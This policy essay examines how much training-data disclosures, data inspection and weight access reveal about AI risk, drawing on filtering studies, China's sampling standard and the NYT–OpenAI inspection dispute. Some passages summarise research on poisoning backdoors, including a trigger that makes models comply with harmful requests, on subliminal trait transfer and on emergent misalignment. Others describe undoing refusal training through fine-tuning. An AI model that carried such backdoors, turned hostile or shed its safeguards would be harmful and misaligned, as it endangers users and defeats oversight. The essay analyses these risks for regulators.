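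When Anthropic filtered training data, the classifier that did best in preliminary tests made the filter worse when the team combined it with one that needed less compute. The model trained on the result scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that the preliminary tests were at fault, because they used documents written by a language model, which differ from real web pages. A developer's claim that its classifier is 96% accurate is therefore poor evidence that the filter worked, unless the developer measured accuracy on real training data.

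### Larger models and other subjects

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering still works as models grow. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text as badly as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. When they removed only the medical words and phrases within documents, the fraction was about 1/7,000, and the filtering reduced the model's ability in related subjects such as biology less. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

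*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As model size increased, models trained without the sensitive data fell further behind those trained with it on the removed subjects, but stayed close on everything else. In the main experiment, which covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, each subject supplied only about 0.25% of the training tokens.

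None of these language models is close to the frontier. The largest are those of O'Brien and colleagues. Training one of them took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, based on a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than 1/400 of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The trend with size suggests that filtering would have a bigger effect on a frontier model, but nobody has published a comparison of two frontier models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered.

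The evidence is also mostly about models' knowledge rather than their behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because a model can learn them only from a small set of documents. Tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge and can arise from ordinary text. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate, possibly because the models had seen too few examples to learn what to avoid. A list of data categories is better evidence about whether a model knows virology than about whether it will deceive its users.

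Even a model's knowledge depends on how the developer used the training data as well as on what the data contained. Roland and colleagues built models with a separate module for each sensitive subject. When they switched off the virology module, the model performed much like one that had never been trained on virology. A developer who used this method could truthfully declare that its training data included virology papers and still offer the public a model with little knowledge from them.

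In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) adjusted the weights during pre-training to make a model worse at medical text. At one billion parameters, the model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only had medical text filtered from its training data. The developer of such a model would have to list medical literature as training data, even though it was used to suppress medical knowledge. A reviewer who relied on the list alone would conclude that this model knew more medicine than the filtered one, when it knew less.

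### Two developers with identical lists

Suppose two developers file descriptions of their new models, Egret and Plover. Both developers list web text, code, licensed scientific journals, user data and synthetic data. They each report a total of more than 10 trillion tokens and say they filtered the data for harmful content.

Egret's developer removed documents on hazardous biology. Plover's developer kept such documents but removed duplicates, personal data and pornography. Both developers' statements on their forms are true, but a regulator who has only the forms cannot tell which model was trained on hazardous biology.

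Real developers use the phrase just as loosely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, mentions "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", but the filters it details cover duplicates, personal data and sexual material, and it leaves filters for individual harms to the future. When OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025, it also wrote that it had filtered for harmful content, but it meant content "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Beam's filtering resembles Plover's, and OpenAI's resembles Egret's.

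Reviewers can't detect this kind of filtering from the declared size of the dataset either. If hazardous biology made up 0.25% of the text, as each subject did in the experiment by Roland and colleagues, Egret's developer would have removed 25 billion tokens out of 10 trillion. The developer would still enter "more than 10 trillion" on the form. Developers can also replace the removed text with other text, as O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did to keep their comparisons fair.

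Finer labels for whole documents would help only up to a point, because models learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on English documents, some of which happened to quote a few words of French. Users could still get basic French out of it. The label "English web text" was accurate but misleading about what the model could do. Hazardous details could go unnoticed in the same way, for instance in a news story or forum post that no one would label as virology.

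A few further questions would tell Egret from Plover.

| Question for the developer | Egret | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Which subjects did the filter remove, and how did you define them? | Hazardous biology, with a written definition and examples | No subject apart from pornography |
| Which languages and stages of training did it cover? | Every language in the data, and every stage including synthetic data | English web pages in pre-training |
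| How much did it remove? | 0.3% of all documents, but 6% of the journals | 4% of all documents, nearly all duplicates |
| How do you know what it missed? | Biologists read a random sample of the documents that passed | No estimate for biology |
| How does the model compare with one trained without the filter? | A small filtered model scored near chance on hazardous biology, and its unfiltered twin did not | No comparison |
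| How well does the model answer biology questions with web search off, and with it on? | Poorly with search off, much better with it on | Well in both cases |

The first question is enough to distinguish these two developers. The others help distinguish a thorough filter from a poor one, such as the English-only filter that let Portuguese virology papers into Heron's training data. The amount of text removed can mislead by itself, since Plover's developer removed far more than Egret's. The comparison with an unfiltered twin is the strongest evidence in the table because it measures the filter's effect instead of describing its design. However, a pair of small models can only suggest how the filter affected the large one.

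Developers seldom volunteer details of how they filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading companies had published about filtering for harmful content and found that none gave precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive", which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright. European regulators can require this information under the AI Act.

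Regulators could also replace the broad categories with ones based on how dangerous the data is. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five levels for biological data. The lowest covers the vast majority of it and carries no restrictions, and the highest covers data about virus variants that are more dangerous than those known in nature. A reviewer would learn far more from "no data above level 1" than from "licensed scientific journals". But Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses to test. They assume that measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than genetic sequences alone, and some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels will have to change.

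### Biological models with viral data left out

The premise that a model lacks what its data lacked has been tested most clearly in biology. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, left out a large set of viral proteins. According to Bloomfield and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues, both models then performed poorly on tests involving the missing viruses, so the premise held up well for the models as released.

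Excluding the data was less effective once other people began to modify the weights. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters. In some cases, fine-tuning quickly restored the ability that the exclusion was meant to prevent, though it carried over less well to more distantly related viruses. The researchers also found signs of relevant knowledge in the released model before any fine-tuning, so the exclusion had not fully removed it. The restored ability was still modest: on one test, the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. This brought it closer to a comparable model trained without exclusions.

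These tests had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not show how much ability the exclusion had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained their own protein models in matched pairs, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations as they grew. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

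Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford's results are less reassuring, because their larger language models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. The experiments are hard to compare, since Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

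The protein study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design, which was already relatively weak on viral proteins. They measured how well the models predict properties of proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert such scores into a risk of harm. They also did not account for the effort of finding the missing data, which is low for proteins because most of the relevant data is public.

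The study also shows why a reviewer should ask exactly what a developer excluded. At one model size, removing the proteins of viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the entries. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 42 times as many, but the effect on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large. When the researchers removed some families of viruses and kept others, the models mostly got worse only at the missing families. A developer that says it excluded viral data could therefore have a model that performs poorly on the viruses that matter most, or one that performs well on them.

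### Other routes to a missing capability

Web search is the easiest way for a model to get information that was excluded from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract in the prompt, which had the same effect as a search tool finding the right page. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also lists search as a limit on what developers can achieve through training. Many commercial models now search the web routinely, so a test without search may not show what they can do in ordinary use.

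O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is fair for facts that are easy to find and understand, but less persuasive when they are scattered across dozens of technical papers, because a capable model can find, combine and explain them for someone who could not do so alone.

A model may also infer what was left out of its training data. Chemistry and cell biology overlap with the study of dangerous agents, and no developer wants to remove either subject. In a limited example of this, Maiwald and colleagues' protein models recovered part of their lost ability on viral proteins after further training on permitted, non-viral data. It is unknown how far a frontier model could get by reasoning from textbook science. The models in the filtering experiments were small and lacked the long training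 in reasoning that frontier models receive, so their failures do not show that a stronger model would also fail.

Post-training can also teach a model capabilities that it did not learn in pre-training. Even if Heron's developer had removed every document about hacking, the contractor's practice tasks could have taught the model to find flaws in software. Synthetic data carries a similar risk, because if an older model trained on unfiltered data writes the training examples for a new one, those examples may include some of what the older model learned. The developer has to filter these examples too, and the regulator cannot tell whether it did from the words "synthetic data" on a form.

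### Where categories are informative

Training data categories tell a reviewer most about specialised models. A reviewer who learns that a model was trained almost entirely on viral genomes knows roughly what it is for and which experts should test it. This made it reasonable for Executive Order 14110 to set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The data for such models is also often public. Anyone can download the Evo 2 dataset and check that the viruses its developers said they excluded are missing, which no outsider can do for a commercial chatbot.

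A verified exclusion is good evidence about the model as it left the developer, but its value as evidence of later risk depends on who can obtain the weights and the missing data. If the weights are public and the data is free to download, $80 of computing may be enough to reverse the exclusion. If the developer keeps the weights secure and controls all fine-tuning, outsiders cannot reverse it this way, and the remaining concerns are search, reasoning and the developer's own post-training. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting access to the data needed to restore a dangerous ability would let developers release some models more safely.

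The usual categories of training data reveal very little about the capabilities of a general model trained on the broad web. Nearly every developer can list "web text", and the web has some material on almost every subject. An unusual entry, such as a licensed archive of virology journals, can help testers plan, but its absence should not reassure them, because the web data may include the same papers. A reviewer would learn more about Plover by spending an afternoon putting biology questions to a version that does not refuse them than by reading the whole list of categories.

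## What a reviewer can find by inspecting the data itself

A reviewer who can search the training data doesn't have to rely on the developer's labels. A few searches would find the papers on hazardous biology in Plover's data, which are missing from its list of categories. But no one can read all of a frontier model's training data. At 250 words a minute, without stopping, one person would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. Reviewers therefore leave most of the reading to software, and how much they find depends heavily on whether they know what to look for.

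### Searching, sorting and matching

The simplest tool is keyword search. Software first builds an index of where each word occurs, and after that a search takes seconds. Infini-gram, a search engine that academic researchers released in 2024, covers 5 trillion tokens of public training text. Keyword search works well for distinctive phrases, such as the name of a pathogen or a line from a novel, but it often misses ideas that people word in different ways. A search for "smallpox" misses a Portuguese paper about "varíola", and it returns thousands of news stories and history essays with no dangerous information.

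Reviewers can find some personal data by its format. Email addresses, phone numbers and bank card numbers follow fixed patterns, so software can search for them without knowing any particular address or number. A forum post in which a woman describes her illness under her real name has no such pattern, so a reviewer needs a classifier to find it.

Classifiers can handle synonyms and, with the right training, other languages. The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 documents in a set of a billion is hazardous, and that a classifier correctly labels 99% of hazardous documents and 99% of harmless ones. It will flag 9,900 of the 10,000 hazardous documents, along with about 10 million harmless ones, so only about one flagged document in a thousand will be hazardous. A second, more accurate classifier can reduce the number of flagged documents, but each stage also misses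 some hazardous ones.

Reviewers can also compare the data with a list of known items. Child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of known abuse images. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from an image, and it stays nearly the same if someone resizes the image. Reviewers can use these lists to search for the images without looking at them. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory did this with LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of web images, and confirmed more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. The method cannot find images that nobody has reported.

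Duplicate detection for text cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two documents share. A publisher can use it to look for its books and articles, and a safety reviewer for the questions of a benchmark, a standard test of a model's ability. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, in which case its score will overstate what it can do with new problems. Duplicate detection catches copies with small changes but often misses a paraphrase or a translation.

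A reviewer can trace where documents came from if the developer kept the web address, the date of collection or the supplier's name. The reviewer could then discover that a crawler had copied a website despite its owner's request not to. The record shows only where the developer got a document, though, so a pirated textbook copied from a hobbyist's website will be listed under that website's address.

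### What a random sample can detect

Searches find what the reviewer thought to look for. Random sampling can also turn up the unexpected, because people read whatever documents the draw produces. If a share p of all documents has some fault, the chance that one randomly drawn document is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n documents are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one faulty document is therefore:

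1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a dataset of a billion documents.

| Faulty documents | Share of the dataset | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 300 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 300,000 |
| 250 | 1 in 4 million | 0.1% | 12 million |

These figures assume that readers recognise a fault whenever they see one. If they notice it only half the time, the effective share is p/2, and the 98% in the table falls to 86%.

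A dataset can contain many faulty documents even if a reviewer finds none in a sample. If a sample of 4,000 documents contains no faults, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true share of faulty documents is below about 3 in 4,000. Within that limit, a dataset of a billion documents could still contain about 750,000 faulty ones.

Reviewers are much more likely to find a small set of documents if they sample each source separately. Suppose a supplier of Portuguese journals contributed 10,000 papers to the billion documents, and 2,000 of them are about virology. A sample of 4,000 documents from the whole dataset has less than a 1% chance of including any of those 2,000, but a sample of 50 papers from that supplier is almost certain to include several. The reviewer first needs a list of suppliers, so regulators have a good reason to ask for one even when they can inspect the data.

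### China's sampling rule

A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), includes sampling checks and has been in effect since 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Service providers carry out the checks, and the authorities and outside evaluators can use the same methods.

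The provider first checks each source, which may be a website, a supplier or a public dataset. It samples the source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not use the source. The standard does not set a size for these samples.

An annex describes how to assess the filtered data. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. Software also checks at least 10% of the data with keywords and classifiers, and at least 98% of that must pass. The annex is for reference, so these sizes and pass rates are recommendations, not strict legal minimums. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, given how fast Chinese companies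 compete and release models.

A sample of 4,000 items is large enough for the rule's purpose, which is to keep common faults below a ceiling. A dataset in which 5% of the items were bad would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing the manual check. But the rule allows rare faults, and a dataset can pass that check with up to 160 bad items in the sample. In a dataset of a billion documents, the software would check at least 100 million, and 2 million of those could fail without affecting the result.

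The standard also has sampling rules for tracing sources. Assessors check the licences of at least 10% of the public datasets and the contracts behind at least 10% of commercial purchases. They sample at least 1,000 items from the provider's self-collected data and look for records of when and where the provider collected them. They check another 100 for material whose owners expressly said not to collect it. A single failure in these checks makes the provider non-compliant, so the standard is much stricter about missing paperwork than about bad content.

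The standard's definition of bad content would be little help to a biosecurity reviewer. It lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy information, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, discrimination and infringement of copyright or privacy, but does not specifically mention knowledge about pathogens or hacking. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 terms and be updated weekly, but it only has to cover the political, violent, obscene and discriminatory categories. Both Egret's and Plover's data could pass, because a scientific paper on a dangerous virus does not fall under any of the 29 kinds.

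Another part of the standard directs providers to inspect the model itself regularly for backdoors. This is sensible because sampling the data is very unlikely to reveal one.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because their datasets are so big. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

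Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

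The pattern was similar in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, a trigger made the model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

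If the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same as datasets grow, random sampling gets worse at finding them. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a sample of 4,000 has a 0.1% chance of including even one (last row of the table above). China's software check covers 10% of the data, so it would almost certainly include some of them, probably about 25. But a keyword list or classifier built to find pornography and sedition isn't designed to detect them, and even if it flagged all 25, that many failures in 100 million documents would not change the result.

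It is uncertain how far this applies to a finished commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier evidence inconclusive. The German backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data alone. They also planted only simple behaviours, and a backdoor that made an AI agent carry out a complicated harmful task might need more documents. Their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.

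The researchers also point out that defenders have an advantage, because an attacker has to plant the documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A reviewer who discovered Heron's trigger phrase by examining the model could find the planted web pages with a keyword search that would take seconds, then trace the sites they came from.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

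A well-informed reader can find something suspicious in planted documents, but may find nothing in the data that causes subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told a teacher model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes acquired the trait, although none of the lists mentioned cats.

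In the researchers' best-known example, the teacher model favoured owls. The student, a small version of GPT-4.1, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on the teacher's lists of numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers got a similar result with a teacher they had trained to behave badly, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations from its lists. Inspecting this data would not help much, because a person, a keyword search and a classifier would all find only numbers.

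Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that only a closely related model picks up the pattern in the numbers. A reviewer could therefore learn more by asking which model wrote the synthetic data, and whether it is related to the model under review, than by reading the data. Developers often use their own earlier models to write synthetic data, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4.

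Other researchers question how general the effect is. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), experiments have shown it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in two small open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers that fine-tune all of a model's weights may have less to worry about. But the paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether LoRA explains the results in OpenAI's models, where the effect has been most reliable.

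### Narrow data with broad effects

A reviewer can sometimes see exactly what is wrong with the data and still not foresee its effect on the model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure software without telling the user. When they asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

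A reviewer who ran a security scanner over the 6,000 examples would easily find the flaws, but would probably report only that the model might write insecure code. Training on these examples made the model broadly hostile, but this did not happen when Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same in both datasets, so a scanner that looked only at the code could not have told them apart.

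Later work suggests that the effect is difficult to predict from the data alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They tried different training schedules to get a model to learn the narrow task without the wider misbehaviour, but found no strong example of this. However, the model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get bad answers. The effect seems to depend on the starting model as well as the examples, so a reviewer who has only the examples lacks some of the information needed to predict it.

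### The inspection of OpenAI's data in the New York Times case

A copyright case gives some idea of what an inspection involves. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles, and several other publishers brought similar cases. Their lawyers and experts were eventually able to search OpenAI's training data. Much of the public detail comes from the publishers' motion for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The motion is one side's account, and the public version is heavily redacted.

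The Times first asked for the information in February 2024, including a complete list of the items in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect its pre-training data, and the parties negotiated the rules for five months. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. The court then ordered the "sandbox" that OpenAI had proposed, a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' teams would work on laptops that OpenAI supplied. Lawyers and experts flew across the country to use it.

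The News Plaintiffs say that they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of searching, and that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance and shut down searches while they were running. Dataconomy (2024) reported that the teams had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November when, on 14 November, OpenAI's engineers mistakenly erased all the search data on one of the teams' two virtual machines. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) reported that the publishers had to redo weeks of work. They then spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself.

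About eight months passed between the publishers' first request and their first search. The American framework for reviewing models before release allows up to 30 days for the whole review. A government reviewer would not face the same legal fight, but would have a harder search, because the publishers knew which articles they were looking for and owned copies of them, while a reviewer looking for hazardous biology would first have to decide what counts as hazardous.

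The most serious dispute is over whether the sandbox was necessary at all. The publishers say OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe, and had used them before the first lawsuit. They say they learned this only in April 2026, when an OpenAI representative testified for a second time, after fact-finding had ended. Outsiders cannot check the claim because the public version of the testimony is largely redacted, according to The New York Times (2026), which was reporting on its own case.

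Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material. In a statement quoted in MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), the company says that it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on the process and that the publishers want to avoid having to prove their case. Whoever is right, a regulator could reduce the risk of such a dispute by requiring the developer to state in a signed answer, at the outset, which search tools it has and which searches it has already run. The regulator could also insist on backing up its own results where the developer cannot erase them.

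A second dispute, over users' conversations with ChatGPT, shows how protecting privacy can defeat an inspection. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with users' identities removed. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025, but an AI tool had blacked out more than 19 billion pieces of text, and the judge called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions arrived a week before fact-finding ended.

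The publishers had also spent months demanding another set of 78 million conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI replied that this dataset had been on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the inspectors had been able to open it for more than a year without knowing what it was. Reviewers can make only limited use of a huge store of files without a catalogue that explains them.

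The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, and OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found that 6.3 million of them were used in training, according to PPC Land. OpenAI argues there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million or so. Those works may never have been in the data, or the searches may have missed them.

A reviewer who finds a text in the training data also learns little about how often the model will repeat it. In the sample of 20 million conversations, OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, and the publishers' experts reported similarly low rates. The publishers object that the sample is unreliable because OpenAI deleted or replaced about 10% of the conversations they had selected, and they want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on it. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that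 the judge had still not decided at the start of November 2026 whether the training was fair use.

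## Who can obtain the weights, and what that says about risk

Training data helps explain what a model can do. Who can obtain the weights determines who can use those abilities, and whether the developer can stop them. In this section, "weight access" means the ability of the public, a business partner, an employee or a thief to get a copy of the weights, not a reviewer's permission to examine them.

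Developers have more options than the open and closed categories that regulators often use. They can keep the weights on their own servers and sell answers through an API, give a copy to a company that runs the model on its own machines, approve downloads one user at a time, or publish the weights for everyone. They can also change the arrangement over time, although they cannot take back weights they have published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, so this is partly the company's account of itself.

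### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

People who download the weights escape the developer's filters and monitoring, and they can undo the refusal training by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Tse and colleagues review research in which a few examples were enough. The attacker doesn't have to write the examples, because the model will produce them if prompted in the right way. Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary data.

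Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of deleting it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training data lasts longer. There is also evidence that the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards and what it can do without them widens as models grow. A reviewer who sees a low rate of harmful answers from a large open-weight model therefore learns very little about what its users will be able to get from it.

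Tse and colleagues point out that once one person removes a model's safeguards and shares the altered copy, anyone can download it. But they also argue that the largest models need so much computing to run and fine-tune that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The cost of computing would be less of an obstacle if someone hosted an altered model and sold access to it.

The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anthropic could count the exchanges because they went through its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such record. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American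 businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is "hard to track".

The developer also cannot take the model back. The European Commission can order a recall, but that will not delete the copies on thousands of private computers. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it.

These losses mostly affect the risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

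### The case for publishing weights

Open weights allow many more people to check a model. A university team can examine the model's internal computations, repeat another team's experiment, or attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Outsiders can test a closed model only in the ways, and for as long as, the developer permits. Wei and colleagues could show how quickly fine-tuning restored Evo 2's missing abilities because its weights were public. If the developer had kept them private, the public would have had to rely on the developer's claim that the exclusion worked.

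Open weights also have practical benefits. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a language that large developers neglect can adapt a model to their language. Security teams can use a model to look for flaws in their own systems, even if a supplier cuts them off. And if only a few companies hold the best models, those companies decide who may use them and on what terms.

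Industry groups made similar arguments in 2026. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* covers an open letter from Nvidia, backed by Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that warned against "premature restrictions". The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open source models* reports that the startups said a broad ban would cripple new American companies and asked for targeted safeguards instead. These companies have money at stake, as do the developers of closed models who favour restrictions.

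The best argument for openness is based on marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks, older open models and closed models whose safeguards they can get around. Users have sometimes overridden closed models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. If a new open model offers only what is already easy to get, withholding it would prevent almost no harm and would sacrifice the benefits of release.

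The US government took this approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote under Executive Order 14110. NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting them. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA also wrote that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases, and it left room for restrictions later. Its advice concerned the models of 2024, so it only weakly supports releasing a much stronger model today.

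Assessing only marginal risk can miss a gradual increase in total risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 5%, each increase looks minor, but the risk ends up 63% higher than at the start. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Reviewers also often lack the evidence to assess marginal risk, because most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

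### How far open models trail closed ones

The added risk of an open model depends partly on how far it trails the best closed ones. Researchers can measure this lag in time. If a closed model first reaches a certain score on a hacking test in January and an open one matches it in September, the lag on that test is eight months. Once a closed model shows a dangerous ability, the lag is roughly how long governments have to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

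Recent descriptions suggest that the gap is small. In July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons Americans use Chinese open-weight models. But neither phrase is a measurement, and a model can be close to the frontier in programming and far behind in virology. Tests of one dangerous ability at a time are more useful to a regulator. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) cites one such test, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities by the British and American testing institutes.

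The lag also depends on how well the developers of closed models guard their services. A rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The resulting model imitates the stronger one without copying its weights, and may have some of the same dangerous abilities. The committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The report comes from Republican committee chairmen who want tougher measures against China, so this claim in particular needs independent evidence.

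Tse and colleagues would match the amount of testing to how far an open model lags behind the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it would get a simpler check. This saves effort, but a model could trail the frontier by a year and still be dangerous if the frontier was already dangerous a year ago. In such a case, the framework's fixed red lines, such as those for biological threats, are a better guide.

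### A weak open model and a strong closed one

Suppose a university publishes the weights of Wren, a small model that scores at chance on hazardous biology even after experts fine-tune it. A million people download it, and some of them remove its safeguards. Heron's weights are closed, but the model can answer many virology questions once its safeguards are removed.

One rough way to compare the two models' risk is to multiply the help each could give an attacker by the number of attackers who can use it without safeguards. Many attackers can use Wren that way, but it would give them close to no help, so the result is small, even though a reviewer who went by release status alone would worry more about Wren. Heron could help an attacker a lot, but nobody outside the company can get it without safeguards as long as the weights stay where they are. If Heron's developer published the weights,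 or someone stole them and posted them online, the result would rise sharply even though the model had not changed.

Release status therefore affects how much a dangerous capability matters, but only testing can show whether the model has one. Tse and colleagues would judge an open model by the most a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning, and a closed model by what it does as deployed. They would also set a lower capability threshold for calling an open model dangerous. Both ideas make sense, but testing Heron as deployed is enough only if its weights are secure. A reviewer also needs to know what Heron can do without safeguards and who might be able to steal the weights.

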